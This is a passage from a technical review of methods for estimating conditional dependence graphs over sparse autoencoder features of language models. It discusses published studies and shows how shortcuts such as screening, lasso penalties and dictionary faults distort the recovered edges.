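All of these methods treat tokens as independent samples, which they are not. Ravikumar and colleagues suspect that their results would also hold for weakly dependent samples, but do not prove it. The training objective of an ordinary SAE also treats tokens as independent. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption fails for a vision model, where a patch's neighbors predict its activation better than random patches from the same image do. The paper also cites an argument that the assumption harms SAEs for language models.

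Dependence between tokens does not bias S much in a large sample, but it makes S noisier. Let rᵢ(k) be the correlation between feature i on one token and the same feature k tokens later. For two unrelated features, n tokens are worth about

n / (1 + 2 Σₖ rᵢ(k) rⱼ(k))

independent ones. If both features fire only on isolated tokens, the sum is close to zero and we lose nothing. The same is true if only one of them persists. But if both have correlations that shrink by a factor of 0.9 with each token, the sample is worth about a tenth of its size, and at 0.99 it is worth a hundredth. A billion tokens are then worth 10 million, and chance correlations are ten times as large.

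A single λ is therefore hard to choose, because a value low enough for features that respond to single words would produce many false edges between features that respond to a document's topic. Using only one token from each document would solve this, but with 1,000 tokens per document it would reduce a billion tokens to a million. A better option is to keep all the tokens and recompute S on random sets of whole documents to measure how much each entry varies. These variances could replace the Gaussian ones in Eftekhari and colleagues' formula, which gives each pair of features its own penalty.

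Adding up each feature's activations over a document and treating documents as the samples changes the graph. McDavid and colleagues point out that, for non-Gaussian data, variables that are independent given the others in single cells are generally not so in sums of even two cells. In their simulations, chain graphs were almost impossible to recover from sums of ten cells.

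## What has been found in graphs estimated from language-model features?

Very few people have estimated a conditional dependence graph over a real dictionary. A 2026 pilot study appears to be the first to do so at full width. It covered the 131,072 features of a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B. On average, about 134 of these features are active on each token of FineWeb, a large collection of web text. The pilot applied a screen, then the nodewise lasso of Meinshausen and Bühlmann, followed by many repeats.

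### A graph over 131,072 features

Each run had four steps.

1. Record activations on random sequences of text, with 200 activation samples per feature.
2. Compute the correlation of each pair of features, convert it to a z-score, and keep the strongest significant candidates for each feature.
3. Regress each feature on its candidates, trying a range of penalties.
4. Draw an edge only if both regressions select it (the AND rule).

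The author did this 30 times with new random samples. Each run also had a control, in which the author shuffled every feature's activations separately and repeated the analysis. Shuffling preserves how often and how strongly each feature fires but destroys all relations between features, so any edges in the shuffled data are due to chance.

| Runs in which an edge appears | Edges | Expected by chance | Estimated false discovery rate |
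|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| At least 3 | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| At least 5 | 15,165 | 1 | 0.007% |
| At least 10 | 5,286 | 0 | 0 |
| At least 20 | 1,389 | 0 | 0 |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 | 0 |

The 96 per cent in the first row makes a single run look worse than it is. Chance edges mostly differ between runs, so each run adds new ones to the total, whereas an edge that recurs is counted only once. The table implies that an average run had roughly 13,000 edges, compared with about 6,600 in a shuffled run, so about half the edges in any one run are probably due to chance.

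The author aimed for a false discovery rate below 10 per cent, and two appearances are enough to achieve this. The resulting graph has 57,047 edges, fewer than one per feature on average, and joins about one in 150,000 of the possible pairs of features.

The significance test in the screen is too lenient for rare features. In a sample of 200,000 tokens, about one in 500 unrelated pairs of features that each fire 20 times will fire together once, which gives a z-score of about 22. The screen probably passes many such chance pairs to the lasso, which may explain why so many edges appear only once. The shuffled data should contain about as many chance pairs, so the control accounts for them.

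### What repetition and shuffling can establish

Statisticians call this kind of filter stability selection. In its standard form, we run an estimator on many random halves of the data and keep the edges that appear in at least a share π of the runs. The expected number of false edges is then at most

q² / ((2π − 1)N)

where q is the average number of edges per run and N is the number of possible pairs. This assumes that the estimator does better than random guessing and that all absent edges are equally likely to get in by mistake. If we apply it to the 1,389 edges that appeared in at least 20 of the pilot's 30 runs, we should expect fewer than 0.1 false ones.

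The formula works only when π is above one half, so it offers no guarantee for edges that appear in just two runs. The pilot's estimate of 3.5 per cent depends entirely on the shuffled controls.

The assumption that errors are equally likely for every pair also seems to be wrong. If 6,600 chance edges per run fell at random among 8.6 billion pairs, we would expect only about two of them to appear in more than one run. The pilot found 1,981, which is what we would expect if all the chance edges fell among about 4,400 features. Some features are evidently much more prone to false edges than others. This is a good reason to use shuffled data, which preserve each feature's individual characteristics, instead of a formula that treats all features alike.

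Neither check can distinguish a direct relation from an indirect one. For example, the lasso can falsely connect a feature to a broad one when its true neighbours are narrower. That edge would recur across runs and disappear when we shuffled the data, so it would pass both checks. The 3.5 per cent therefore estimates only the share of edges that join features with no relation at all, and the share without a direct relation could be much higher. A stricter control would simulate activations that keep the indirect relations but lack the edge being tested.

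Features can stay active across neighbouring tokens, which makes chance correlations between them larger. Shuffling tokens one by one also removes this persistence, so the shuffled data will understate the number of chance edges if the samples include many tokens from the same passages. Moving each feature's activations between documents in whole blocks would preserve most of the persistence.

Finally, repeated runs give no information about pairs that never reach the regression. A pair that fails the screen in every run cannot become an edge, however strong its partial correlation.

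Requiring an edge to appear in more runs is not always better, because an edge that each run has a 90 per cent chance of detecting has only a 4 per cent chance of appearing in all 30. If two appearances are enough, even an edge with a 10 per cent chance of detection per run has an 82 per cent chance of qualifying. The 302 edges that appear in every run are thus a small and unusual selection, probably weighted towards features that fire often.

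### The modules in the pilot graph

The author inspected only these 302 edges by hand. They join 227 features, less than 0.2 per cent of the dictionary. The largest connected component has 98 features, and the rest are a few smaller components and many tiny ones. Most of the tiny components seem to be duplicated features with similar decoder directions, and the author left them out of the interpretation.

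The smaller components are easy to interpret:

- nine features for possessive pronouns and some of their context,
- nine for forms of "to be" followed by a description,
- seven for "which", "who" or "that" followed by a verb,
- five for "has been", alone or before particular words.

The 98-feature component is less tidy. The author divided it into communities, many of which contain a feature that does not fit the others. Two communities mix technical jargon, legal language, code and formal names. Another covers uses of the number 2 as a prefix.

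As expected, the clearest groups are grammatical. Words like "has been" occur in all kinds of text, so their features fire often enough to give the same edges in every sample. The author describes these components as mostly a linguistic backbone and wants to make the larger set of 57,047 edges usable. Someone studying a particular subject could also remove generic features first. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) takes this approach because dictionaries mix a domain's concepts with generic and weakly grounded features.

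Edge strength was only weakly related to decoder similarity. This suggests that the graph contains information that the decoder directions alone do not, but it doesn't show that the information is correct. The author had no independent labels for which features should be joined, and it is easy to find a theme in a group of features after seeing the group.

The paper lists several limitations. The activations are not Gaussian, so the graph is not a true precision graph. The graph also depends on the correlations used for screening and on several settings that need more testing. Each run had only one shuffled control. All the samples come from the same dataset, so stability across them does not show that the features or edges are faithful to the model.

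### A second study, with a different screen

*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, a paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, appears to develop the pilot's approach. Like the pilot, it combines a screen, the nodewise lasso, resampling and null controls, and uses Gemma Scope SAEs. It adds a second dataset, WMDP-bio, a collection of biology texts used in research on hazardous knowledge.

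The abstract describes the graphs as sparse, stable under resampling and modular, with many neighbourhoods of related features. Some of their structure appears in both datasets and some in only one. The shared structure is better evidence than the pilot's, because resampling web text cannot show whether an edge would also appear in text on a different subject. The edges specific to one dataset may be equally real, because partial correlations depend on the distribution of text, and biology papers combine topics differently from web text.

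The two studies seem to disagree about correlation. The pilot's author calls the graph a refinement of the correlations between features, while the abstract of *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* says that raw correlations do not explain its graphs well. The difference may come from the screen. The later paper calls its screen "support-based", which probably means that it selects candidates by the tokens on which features fire, instead of by the size of their correlation. (A screen like this could still lose features that never fire together.)

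Both descriptions could also be true of the same graph. In the chain A–B–C, all three pairs are strongly correlated and would pass a correlation screen, but only A–B and B–C are edges. Every edge in such a graph has a notable correlation, but a high correlation doesn't reliably indicate an edge. To find out whether this happened, we would need to compare the correlations of the selected edges with those of the candidates the lasso rejected.

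Resampling text also leaves the dictionary fixed. If we retrained the SAE from a different random start, some features and their edges might not reappear. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* estimates the probability that a feature similar to each one appears in an independently trained SAE. The features that reappear carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. It would make sense to estimate a graph over these features first, or to estimate graphs for two SAEs and match their features. A blog post, *Understanding Language Models 2*, similarly argues that we should require consistent features before trying to recover relations between them.

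### Regression from one layer to the next

Other researchers have estimated relations between features in different layers. The direction of any influence is then known, because a model computes its layers in order. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024), Lerner, Balcells and colleagues linked features in adjacent layers by correlational measures and found that many features pass through from the previous layer, while others resemble logical combinations of earlier features. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025), Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues matched features by cosine similarity, which requires no data, and used the matches to steer a model by amplifying or suppressing features. Both methods link pairs of features without accounting for the other features.

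CircuitLasso does account for them. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, regress every feature in one layer on all the features in an earlier one. If Zᵢ and Zⱼ hold the activations in the two layers, they minimise

‖Zⱼ − AᵀZᵢ‖² + λ Σ|A|

and treat the large entries of A as directed edges. An edge means that an earlier feature helps to predict a later one, given the other features in the earlier layer. It does not account for other features in the later layer, as a partial correlation over both layers would.

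One study estimated a graph for GPT-2 small, using SAEs with 32,768 features in each of 12 layers. The text consisted of 8,551 sentences from CoLA, a dataset for judging whether sentences are grammatical. The graph contains a chain of features for words ending in "-self", which runs from layer 8 to layer 12. Another feature in layer 9 seems to merge two features from layer 8.

The graph also contains an edge that Yin and colleagues call spurious, from a feature for hunger and thirst in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12. They attribute it to words that often occur together in the dataset, such as those in "He said that himself was hungry". The edge cannot be causal in that sentence because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so nothing it computes at "hungry" can affect the earlier word "himself".

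This mistake is possible because CircuitLasso averages each feature's activations over a whole sentence, so two features that fire on different words look as if they fire together. The averaging also leaves only 8,551 observations for 32,768 predictors. Averaging over tokens poses the same problem we saw with gene activity, where graphs estimated from sums over several cells can differ greatly from those for single cells.

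The final step of the regression, which predicts whether a sentence is grammatical from the features in the last layer, also generalises poorly. Its accuracy was 96 per cent on the training sentences but only 73 per cent on new ones. Accuracy on new sentences was still 69 per cent when the penalty was so strong that almost no weights remained.

CircuitLasso's accuracy figures come from a different test, InterpBench, which is a set of small transformers whose true circuits are known. These circuits are made of components such as attention heads rather than SAE features. Yin and colleagues counted the missing and extra edges in CircuitLasso's graphs on 16 synthetic tasks and one real task.

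| Method | Average wrong edges | Time per task |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 s |
| CircuitLasso, non-linear | 2.84 | About 60 s |
| Attribution patching | 3.61 | 33.7 s |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 2.98 | 49.1 s |

The two patching methods use gradients to estimate the effects of interventions. CircuitLasso is about as accurate as they are and several times faster, but matching their accuracy is a low standard. The 16 synthetic circuits have only 3.3 edges on average, so a method that reported no edges would make 3.3 errors per task. CircuitLasso makes about 2.3 errors per task and finds about 43 per cent of the true edges, while the better patching method finds about half.

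Yin and colleagues also tested their GPT-2 graph by intervention. When they removed features from the model itself, the features in their circuit accounted for its behaviour about as well as those found by SHIFT, an intervention-based method, which supports their choice of features. They tested edges in their linear approximation instead, by setting entries of A to zero and recomputing its prediction. This shows which coefficients matter in the regression, but GPT-2 may not use the corresponding links. A direct test would suppress a feature in layer 8, for example, and check whether its supposed child in layer 9 changes.

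### Relations between tokens

A feature on one token can also help to predict a different feature later in the text. Song, Sun and colleagues, in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025), model both kinds of relation together. If zₜ is the vector of features at token t, their model is

zₜ = Σ_τ B_τ zₜ₋τ + M zₜ + εₜ

The matrices B_τ contain the effects of features τ tokens earlier, M contains the relations between features on the same token, and εₜ is independent noise. The method learns the features and their relations at the same time, instead of starting from a finished SAE.

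This model is closely related to a precision matrix. If each noise term has a variance of 1, the precision matrix of the features, given the earlier tokens, is

Θ = (I − M)ᵀ(I − M)

An edge in M usually gives an edge in Θ. But two features that both affect a third also get an edge in Θ. In the earlier example, B fires in response to either A or C, so A and C get an edge in Θ, even though M would contain only their effects on B.

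Song and colleagues trained the model on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, over 50 million tokens. They used 768, 3,072 or 6,144 features and looked back up to 20 tokens. They found a link from "appeals" to a later "affirmed" in legal texts, and another, with a coefficient of 0.81, from adjectives of nationality to the nouns that follow them. Relations between features on the same token were weaker. For example, a feature for months and one for full dates had a coefficient of 0.02.

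Known relations were checked by dividing the coefficient for a pair of features expected to be related by the standard deviation of all coefficients in the matrix. The scores were 20.0 for legal text, 8.6 for XML and 2.7 for emails. A regression on ordinary SAE features scored below 1 in all three cases.

These scores are hard to compare, because a penalty that shrinks most coefficients towards zero also shrinks their standard deviation and so raises the score. The email result is also weak, because with 3,072 features the matrix has 9.4 million entries, and if they were normally distributed, about 37,000 would score above 2.66 by chance.

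The evidence from artificial data is better, as the method recovered the hidden variables with a correlation of about 0.9 for up to 1,024 dimensions. However, the theorem behind the method assumes there are no more features than entries in the activation vector, which has 768 for this model, and most of the examples come from the version with 3,072 features. Song and colleagues leave interventions that use the learned relations to future work.

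### Features that share a curve

Some groups of features jointly represent a quantity that varies continuously, such as temperature or the day of the week. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, use a dependency graph to find such groups. They fit an Ising model, whose couplings correspond to the entries in Θ. They reject Gaussian methods because SAE activations are sparse and cannot be negative, and because the number of active features per token is often fixed.

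The couplings are positive when the same few features fire along the whole curve and negative when each feature covers its own stretch. The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 8B fall between these cases, with many overlapping features for each curve. For calendar years, some features respond to the last digit, and so fire every ten years, while others respond to the decade. Such a group can have edges of both signs, so the method ignores the signs when it divides the graph into communities.

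They first tested this on artificial data with 48 known shapes and SAEs of 512 features. The communities matched the true shapes well when about 8 to 16 features were active at once, but less well when many more or fewer were active. They then applied the method to a Llama SAE with 32,768 features. It found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as an unexpected one for measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. The paper does not report how many of the 32,768 features the model included at once, so it is unclear how well the fitting scales.

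Bhalla and colleagues also compared five ways of measuring how features are related. They took three features each for colours, days and temperature and checked which measures separated the three groups. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one feature fires when another does) separated the groups most clearly, while ordinary correlations and decoder similarity failed to separate them.

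This supports looking beyond correlation and decoder directions, but only mildly, because the test covers just nine features. It is not evidence that we need to account for all the other features, since conditional co-activation worked about as well without doing so. The comparison also omits partial correlations, so we cannot tell whether the nodewise lasso would have succeeded.

Their interventions do not test the edges either, because the curves came directly from the activations, without the graph. When they moved Llama's activations along the curves, its answers changed smoothly, for example from one day of the week to the next. This shows that the model uses the curves, but an edge between two features could still be wrong. They consider grouping features after training a workaround that is unreliable when features respond to several things at once.

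### Interventions on whole modules

The strongest causal evidence for groups of SAE features comes from work that does not estimate conditional dependence. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses joint firing on a handful of prompts to find modules for concepts, such as a country, and relations, such as "capital city of".

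Removing a module changed the model's answers in predictable ways, and amplifying one produced answers that fit the amplified concept or relation instead of the prompt. Amplifying a concept module and a relation module together combined their effects. Most concept modules were present from the first layer, while the more abstract relation modules were concentrated in later layers. The modules captured concepts and relations more fully than single features did, but were still specific.

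So groups of features that fire together can have real effects on a model, even if the grouping doesn't correct for indirect relations. But intervening on a whole module doesn't show which edges inside it are right. If A, B and C form a chain, a co-activation graph will probably also join A and C. Removing all three features has the same effect whether or not the graph includes that edge.

Edges between features in the same layer are especially hard to test because these features can't affect each other on the same token. Researchers could instead remove modules found in a partial-correlation graph, do the same with modules of equal size from a co-activation graph, and compare how specific the effects are. If the partial-correlation modules did no better, there would be little reason to find modules by estimating the precision matrix.

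## Do the shortcuts distort the edges that interpretability researchers want?

Some shortcuts distort these edges, and the damage depends on the kind of edge. No published study appears to have measured how many true edges a screen, a block cut or a high penalty loses on SAE features. The two studies that estimated graphs over real dictionaries report which edges recur, but they had no list of correct edges to check them against. But SAE features have simple firing patterns, so we can often calculate what each shortcut would do to the edges between them.

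### Near-duplicates

Suppose A and C have a correlation of 0.5, and we then train a wider dictionary in which A has a near-copy, A′. The copies have a correlation of 0.99 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with C. If ρ is the correlation between the copies and r their correlation with C, the partial correlation of A and C given A′ is

r √(1 − ρ) / √((1 + ρ)(1 − r²))

which is only 0.04 here. With five copies it would be 0.013. This involves no shortcut, no penalty and no sampling error. The 0.04 is correct, because A adds almost nothing about C once we know A′, but someone reading the graph could easily conclude that the concept behind A has little to do with C. Widening a dictionary can therefore erase edges even if we estimate Θ perfectly.

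The nodewise lasso makes the problem worse. With λ at 0.1, the regression for C keeps both copies only if their sample correlations with C differ by less than about 0.004. In samples of 200 from Gaussian variables, chance produces a bigger difference about two-thirds of the time, and the lasso then keeps only the copy more strongly correlated with C. The regression for A keeps A′ and drops C at any λ above 0.01, and the regression for A′ likewise keeps A and drops C. The AND rule therefore deletes both edges to C and leaves only the edge between the copies, however many tokens we collect. The OR rule keeps at least one of the edges to C.

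The graphical lasso handles this case better. With exact correlations and λ at 0.1, it connects C to both copies, with partial correlations of 0.13. The penalty reduces the fitted correlation between the copies to 0.81, so each copy still helps predict C when the other is known.

The pilot study, *preliminary results on building graphs from saes*, used the AND rule on 131,072 features, and most of the tiny components formed by its stable edges were groups of duplicate features. This matches the calculation's prediction, but duplicates with no other relations would produce the same result. Merging the duplicates before estimating the graph might have revealed any edges they had to other features.

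Keeping only the edges that recur across repeated runs loses still more edges. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) proves that the lasso tends to choose only one of a group of highly correlated variables, so different runs can choose different members of the group. A variable with a weaker effect but no copies can then be selected more often than any of them. If each of two copies has a 50 per cent chance of being selected in each run under the OR rule, each has only about a 5 per cent chance of being selected in at least 20 of 30 runs.

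Merging copies before estimation fixes most of this. The average of A and A′ has a correlation of 0.501 with C, so the original edge returns at full strength. We still have to decide how similar two features must be to merge them, and a loose rule would merge features that differ in interesting ways.

### Mutual exclusion

Suppose two on–off features fire on shares q₁ and q₂ of the tokens, but never together. The average of their product is zero, so their covariance is −q₁q₂. Their variances are q₁(1 − q₁) and q₂(1 − q₂), which gives a correlation of

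−√( q₁q₂ / ((1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)) )

If two features never fire together and each fires at rate q, their correlation is −q / (1 − q). This is the most negative correlation possible at that rate, and it is close to zero when q is small. Rare features can therefore look almost uncorrelated even if they never fire together.

| Firing rate of each feature | Correlation if they never fire together | Tokens needed to establish this |
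|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.11 | 2,600 |
| 1% | −0.010 | 260,000 |
| 0.1% | −0.0010 | 26 million |
| 0.01% | −0.0001 | 2.6 billion |

The last column gives the sample size at which two independent features would fire together about 26 times on average. With that many tokens, it is very unlikely that even one of the 8.6 billion pairs in a dictionary of 131,072 features would have zero joint firings if the features in each pair were independent. The calculation assumes that tokens are independent.

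Two independent features that each fire on 0.1 per cent of tokens would fire together about 1,000 times in a billion tokens, so if they never do, that is overwhelming evidence that they are dependent. But any rule based on the size of the correlation discards the pair, because positive correlations between rare features can be large by chance, while negative ones are always small. The usual formula would set λ at about 0.0002, which is low enough to keep the pair. However, we saw that λ has to be above 0.001 to keep out features that fire once per million tokens and happen to coincide once.

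A significance test works better as a first step, because with a billion tokens a correlation of −0.001 is about 32 standard errors from zero. If we then keep only each feature's strongest candidates, as the pilot did, we will probably still drop the pair. If the pair reaches the regression, the lasso sets its coefficient to zero unless λ is below 0.001 or adjusting for another feature strengthens the relation.

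Logistic regression does not solve this either. A penalised fit starts with every coefficient at zero, and whether a coefficient moves off zero depends on the covariance between the two features, which is as small as before.

Bhalla and colleagues did find strong negative couplings between features that cover separate stretches of a curve. But the features in their artificial test fired on 0.6 to 5 per cent of samples on average, depending on the SAE, which made the mutual exclusion much easier to detect. Features in their Llama dictionary fire at an average rate of 0.2 per cent, since 64 of 32,768 are active at a time. The formula may partly explain why ordinary correlations failed to group the features in their comparison.

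Choosing the text carefully can also help. Among the sentences that Bhalla and colleagues used to study days of the week, a feature for a single day would fire on about one in seven. Two such features would have a correlation of about −0.17, compared with near zero in ordinary text. The graph would then describe only sentences about days, but that may be enough to tell whether the features exclude each other.

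### General and specific features

Exclusion is easier to see when the two features belong to the same family. In the earlier example, a general feature fires on 1 per cent of tokens, and two specific features each fire on a tenth of those tokens. Accounting for the general feature changes the correlation between the specific features from −0.001 to −0.11. When the general feature fires and one specific feature does not, the other becomes more likely.

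For rare features, a simple approximation describes such families. If each specific feature covers a share s of the general feature's tokens, and all of them together cover a share c, the partial correlation between two specific features is about

−s / (1 − c + s)

and the one between a specific feature and the general one is the square root of s / (1 − c + s). With nine specific features that each cover a tenth of the tokens, the values are −0.5 and 0.71. The marginal correlation between the specific features is still −0.001. The more completely a family covers its general concept, the stronger the edges that a correlation screen will miss.

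A joint estimator can find these edges. With exact correlations and two specific features, the graphical lasso joins them when λ is below about 0.06, and the nodewise lasso does so when λ is below about 0.08. Both methods find the edge only if the general feature is included in the same problem.

Absorption can remove the edge even without a shortcut. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of a feature for Asia that becomes one for "Asia except India". If the general feature here likewise stops firing whenever either specific feature fires, it fires on 0.8 per cent of tokens, and no two of the three features fire together.

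| Pair | Marginal, no absorption | Partial, no absorption | Marginal, absorbed | Partial, absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General–specific | 0.31 | 0.33 | −0.003 | −0.003 |
| Specific–specific | −0.001 | −0.11 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

Absorption flips the sign of the relation between general and specific features, but a reader of the graph would probably never see this, because at any λ above 0.003 no edges connect the features in the family.

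Partial absorption weakens the edges but does not change their sign unless it is nearly complete. If the general feature fires at a fifth of its usual strength alongside a specific one, the correlation between the two is 0.07 instead of 0.31, and the specific features' partial correlation with each other is about −0.006. Chanin and colleagues found that partial absorption does not require a strict hierarchy. In one of their artificial datasets, the specific feature fired without the general one 5 per cent of the time, and the SAE still reduced the general feature's activation when both were present.

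This may be hard to avoid by training SAEs better. The post *paper dictionary learning identifiability for understanding* argues that an optimal dictionary cannot contain both a "dog" feature and a "labrador" feature that fires only when "dog" does. Its condition for a stable pair depends on how each feature varies while the other is inactive, and "labrador" does not vary when "dog" is inactive. If this is right, the general–specific edges are missing because of what SAEs optimise, and no estimator can recover them from the activations alone.

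Families can also collapse in the other direction. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, considers k specific concepts that are active at once and share a common direction. Each also has a part of its own, of size α. Representing all of them separately costs k times the price of one active feature. Representing only the shared direction costs that price once, plus an error of α²k. The shared direction alone is therefore cheaper when the price exceeds

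α²k / (k − 1)

Above that boundary, the optimal dictionary does not contain the specific features, so the family is missing from the graph. When only one specific concept is active at a time, the boundary is infinite, so this mechanism does not affect families whose members are mutually exclusive.

Recomputing the general feature's activation before estimating the graph might repair this. When a specific feature absorbs a general one, the specific feature's decoder direction contains part of the general direction, so we could add that part back. This is untested, and it would bring in contributions from unrelated features whose directions happen to overlap with the general one.

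Some evidence from other fields suggests that penalised estimators have difficulty with families. In *On the inconsistency of ℓ1-penalised sparse precision matrix estimation*, Heinävaara, Leppä-aho and colleagues (2016) studied the graphical lasso and CLIME on models in which a few variables drive many others. On models derived from real gene data, the assumptions behind the usual guarantees never held, even for networks of modest size, and the methods became unreliable in larger ones. SAE features may have the same problem, but they are much sparser than gene data, so these results can't be used to estimate the loss.

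### Hubs and dense features

Hubs interfere with nearly every shortcut. They merge components, which makes exact splitting less useful, and leaving a hub out of a block adds false edges among its neighbours. If each feature keeps only its k strongest candidates, the AND rule also limits every feature to at most k edges. The pilot used both the candidate limit and the AND rule, so its graph could not contain a larger hub. Under the OR rule, a hub can still gain edges through its neighbours' lists.

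A uniform penalty also falls more heavily on hubs' edges, even after we standardise the features. In the family of one general and nine specific features, each general–specific edge has a partial correlation of 0.71 and an entry in Θ of about 3.1 in absolute value. Two features with the same partial correlation but no other relations would have an entry of 1.4. The graphical lasso penalises the entries, so the penalty on each of the hub's edges is more than twice as large.

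*Identifying Network Hubs with the Partial Correlation Graphical LASSO* gives an example in which precision-matrix entries of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to partial correlations of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 in absolute value, so the graphical lasso penalises the weakest relation most. The paper proves that penalising partial correlations instead can recover the correct graph under a condition that is often much weaker than the graphical lasso's, and its simulations show the benefit for hubs. However, the method scored poorly on Nguyen and Basu's larger hub graphs, so it probably needs a lot of data, which we have for common features but not for rare ones.

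Another approach adjusts the penalty for likely hubs. *Estimating Sparse Networks with Hubs* (2019) does this for microbial networks with a few hubs and many variables that have few neighbours. The adjustment helps only if the first guess at the hubs is good.

We can also look for hubs without estimating the graph. Sánchez Gómez, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Hub Detection in Gaussian Graphical Models*, define a hub as a variable whose squared entries in Θ have an unusually large sum. They prove that hubs stand out in the leading eigenvectors of Θ, so the eigenvectors are enough to find them. Their method found hubs more accurately than existing methods in simulations, and identified several genes connected to tumour development in prostate cancer data.

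If an SAE's features were ranked by this score, near-duplicates would fill the top of the list, ahead of genuine hubs. Two standardised features with a correlation of 0.99 and no other relations each score about 5,000, while a hub with 100 neighbours, each at a partial correlation of 0.09, scores only about 32. The paper on penalised partial correlations contains a similar warning about strongly correlated variables, which is another reason to merge copies first.

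Dense features produce a different kind of misleading edge. Sun and colleagues found that most of them, especially those that fire on more than 30 per cent of tokens, come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains why. SAE activations cannot be negative, so a quantity that is positive or negative on most tokens needs one feature for each sign. In the simple case of a single quantity, the paper shows that the best SAE has one feature if the quantity is sparse and two opposite features if it is dense. The pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative activations.

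The two halves of such a pair rarely fire together. If each fires on 40 per cent of tokens and they never coincide, their correlation is −0.67, hundreds of times stronger than the correlation between two typical features that never coincide. The strongest negative edges in a feature graph may therefore join two halves of the same quantity. We can prevent this by subtracting one half from the other and treating the result as a single variable.

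### Rare features and links between topics

The strength of a correlation is a poor guide to how much evidence supports it. The table compares four relations in a billion tokens, again for on–off features.

| Relation | Correlation | Joint firings | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fires once per million tokens, half the time together | 0.50 | 500 | 0.001 |
| One fires once per million tokens, always with one that fires on 1% | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 |
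| From different topics, each fires once per 10,000 tokens, 2% of the time together | 0.02 | 2,000 | 10 |
| Each fires on 0.1% of tokens, never together | −0.001 | 0 | 1,000 |

If the tokens are independent, all four relations are far beyond what chance would produce, but common rules would remove different ones. Setting λ to 0.05 keeps only the first. Dropping features with fewer than 10,000 firings removes the first two and keeps the others. A sample of 200,000 tokens will probably contain no joint firings for any of the four, so an analysis of short runs would miss them all.

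The second relation is weak because the two features fire at very different rates, which limits their correlation no matter how much data we have. Any fixed cut-off therefore first removes links from the rarest features to the most general ones.

The shortcuts can also lose links between distant topics, because a feature usually has many stronger relations within its own topic, and these fill its list of candidates. Clustering makes this worse because it splits the features into blocks with weak links between them, then cuts those links. A researcher who wants to know how a model connects chemistry with cooking would need those links. The bridge method can keep such a link only if no other path joins the two topics.

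Winnicki and colleagues look for concepts that bridge topics in a biology textbook. They divide the number of sentences containing both features by the number containing either, and keep each feature's strongest neighbours. This measure penalises unequal rates even more than correlation does. If a rare feature appears only with a common one, the score equals the ratio of their rates, so at the token rates in the second row it would be 0.0001, while the correlation would be 0.01. Some bridges survive in their example, but we do not know how many the rule removed.

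Features from two topics often fire on different words of the same sentence, and a graph estimated from single tokens would miss that relation. A separate graph estimated from sentence counts might therefore be better for finding links between topics, even though averaging over text can create indirect edges.

### Faults in the dictionary

Some wrong edges would remain even if we estimated Θ exactly, because the features do not match the model's concepts. Two causes of this mismatch are absorption and a badly chosen number of active features per token.

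*Sparse but Wrong* shows this on artificial data with known concepts. In a small example, two of five concepts were active on average, and one concept was correlated with each of the other four. An SAE that allowed two active features learned all five concepts correctly. When the limit was 1.8, the features for the other four concepts each included a bit of the correlated concept's direction. When the correlations were negative, they included a negative component of that direction instead.

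The training objective rewards this mixing. In a larger example with 50 concepts, of which 11 were active on average, an SAE limited to 5 active features had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. Raising the limit to the right value late in training did not fully repair the features. A limit that was too high also caused mixing, but left many features correct.

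This probably hides real relations in a graph of activations as well as adding false ones. If sparsity keeps the SAE from activating separate features for two related concepts, one feature's direction represents both, and the features fire together less often than the concepts occur together. Part of the relation then appears only in the decoder.

In the paper, SAEs with 32,768 features for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B detected known concepts best when around 200 features were active per token. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active. The pilot's SAE averaged 134, but it is for a much larger model, so we cannot tell whether that is too few.

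The SAE's width also affects the edges. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE merges correlated concepts if it has fewer features than the model has concepts, and they consider this almost certain to happen in language models. A wider SAE should merge fewer concepts but may contain more near-copies of the same feature, which weaken one another's edges. There may be no width that avoids both problems.

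If exactly k features of a TopK SAE fire on every token and we reduce the activations to on–off values, the values of all the other features determine each feature's value, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. Adding a penalty lets us estimate a graph anyway, but that graph partly reflects the SAE's fixed number of active features instead of the text.

We can partly separate estimator error from dictionary error by changing one at a time. If an edge disappears when we relax the screen or lower λ, with the dictionary fixed, the estimator is responsible. If it disappears when we retrain the SAE with a different number of active features, the dictionary is a more likely cause. The second test requires matching features between SAEs, which is uncertain.

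### Which shortcuts harm which edges

The table summarises the harm from each shortcut. "No loss" means no loss compared with the full graphical lasso at the same λ.

| Shortcut | Near-duplicates | Mutual exclusion | General–specific | Hubs | Rare or distant links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact splitting | No loss | No loss | No loss | No loss, but saves little time | No loss |
| Raising λ until components fit | Little harm | Loses nearly all between rare features | Loses pairs with very different rates | Loses weaker edges | Loses most |
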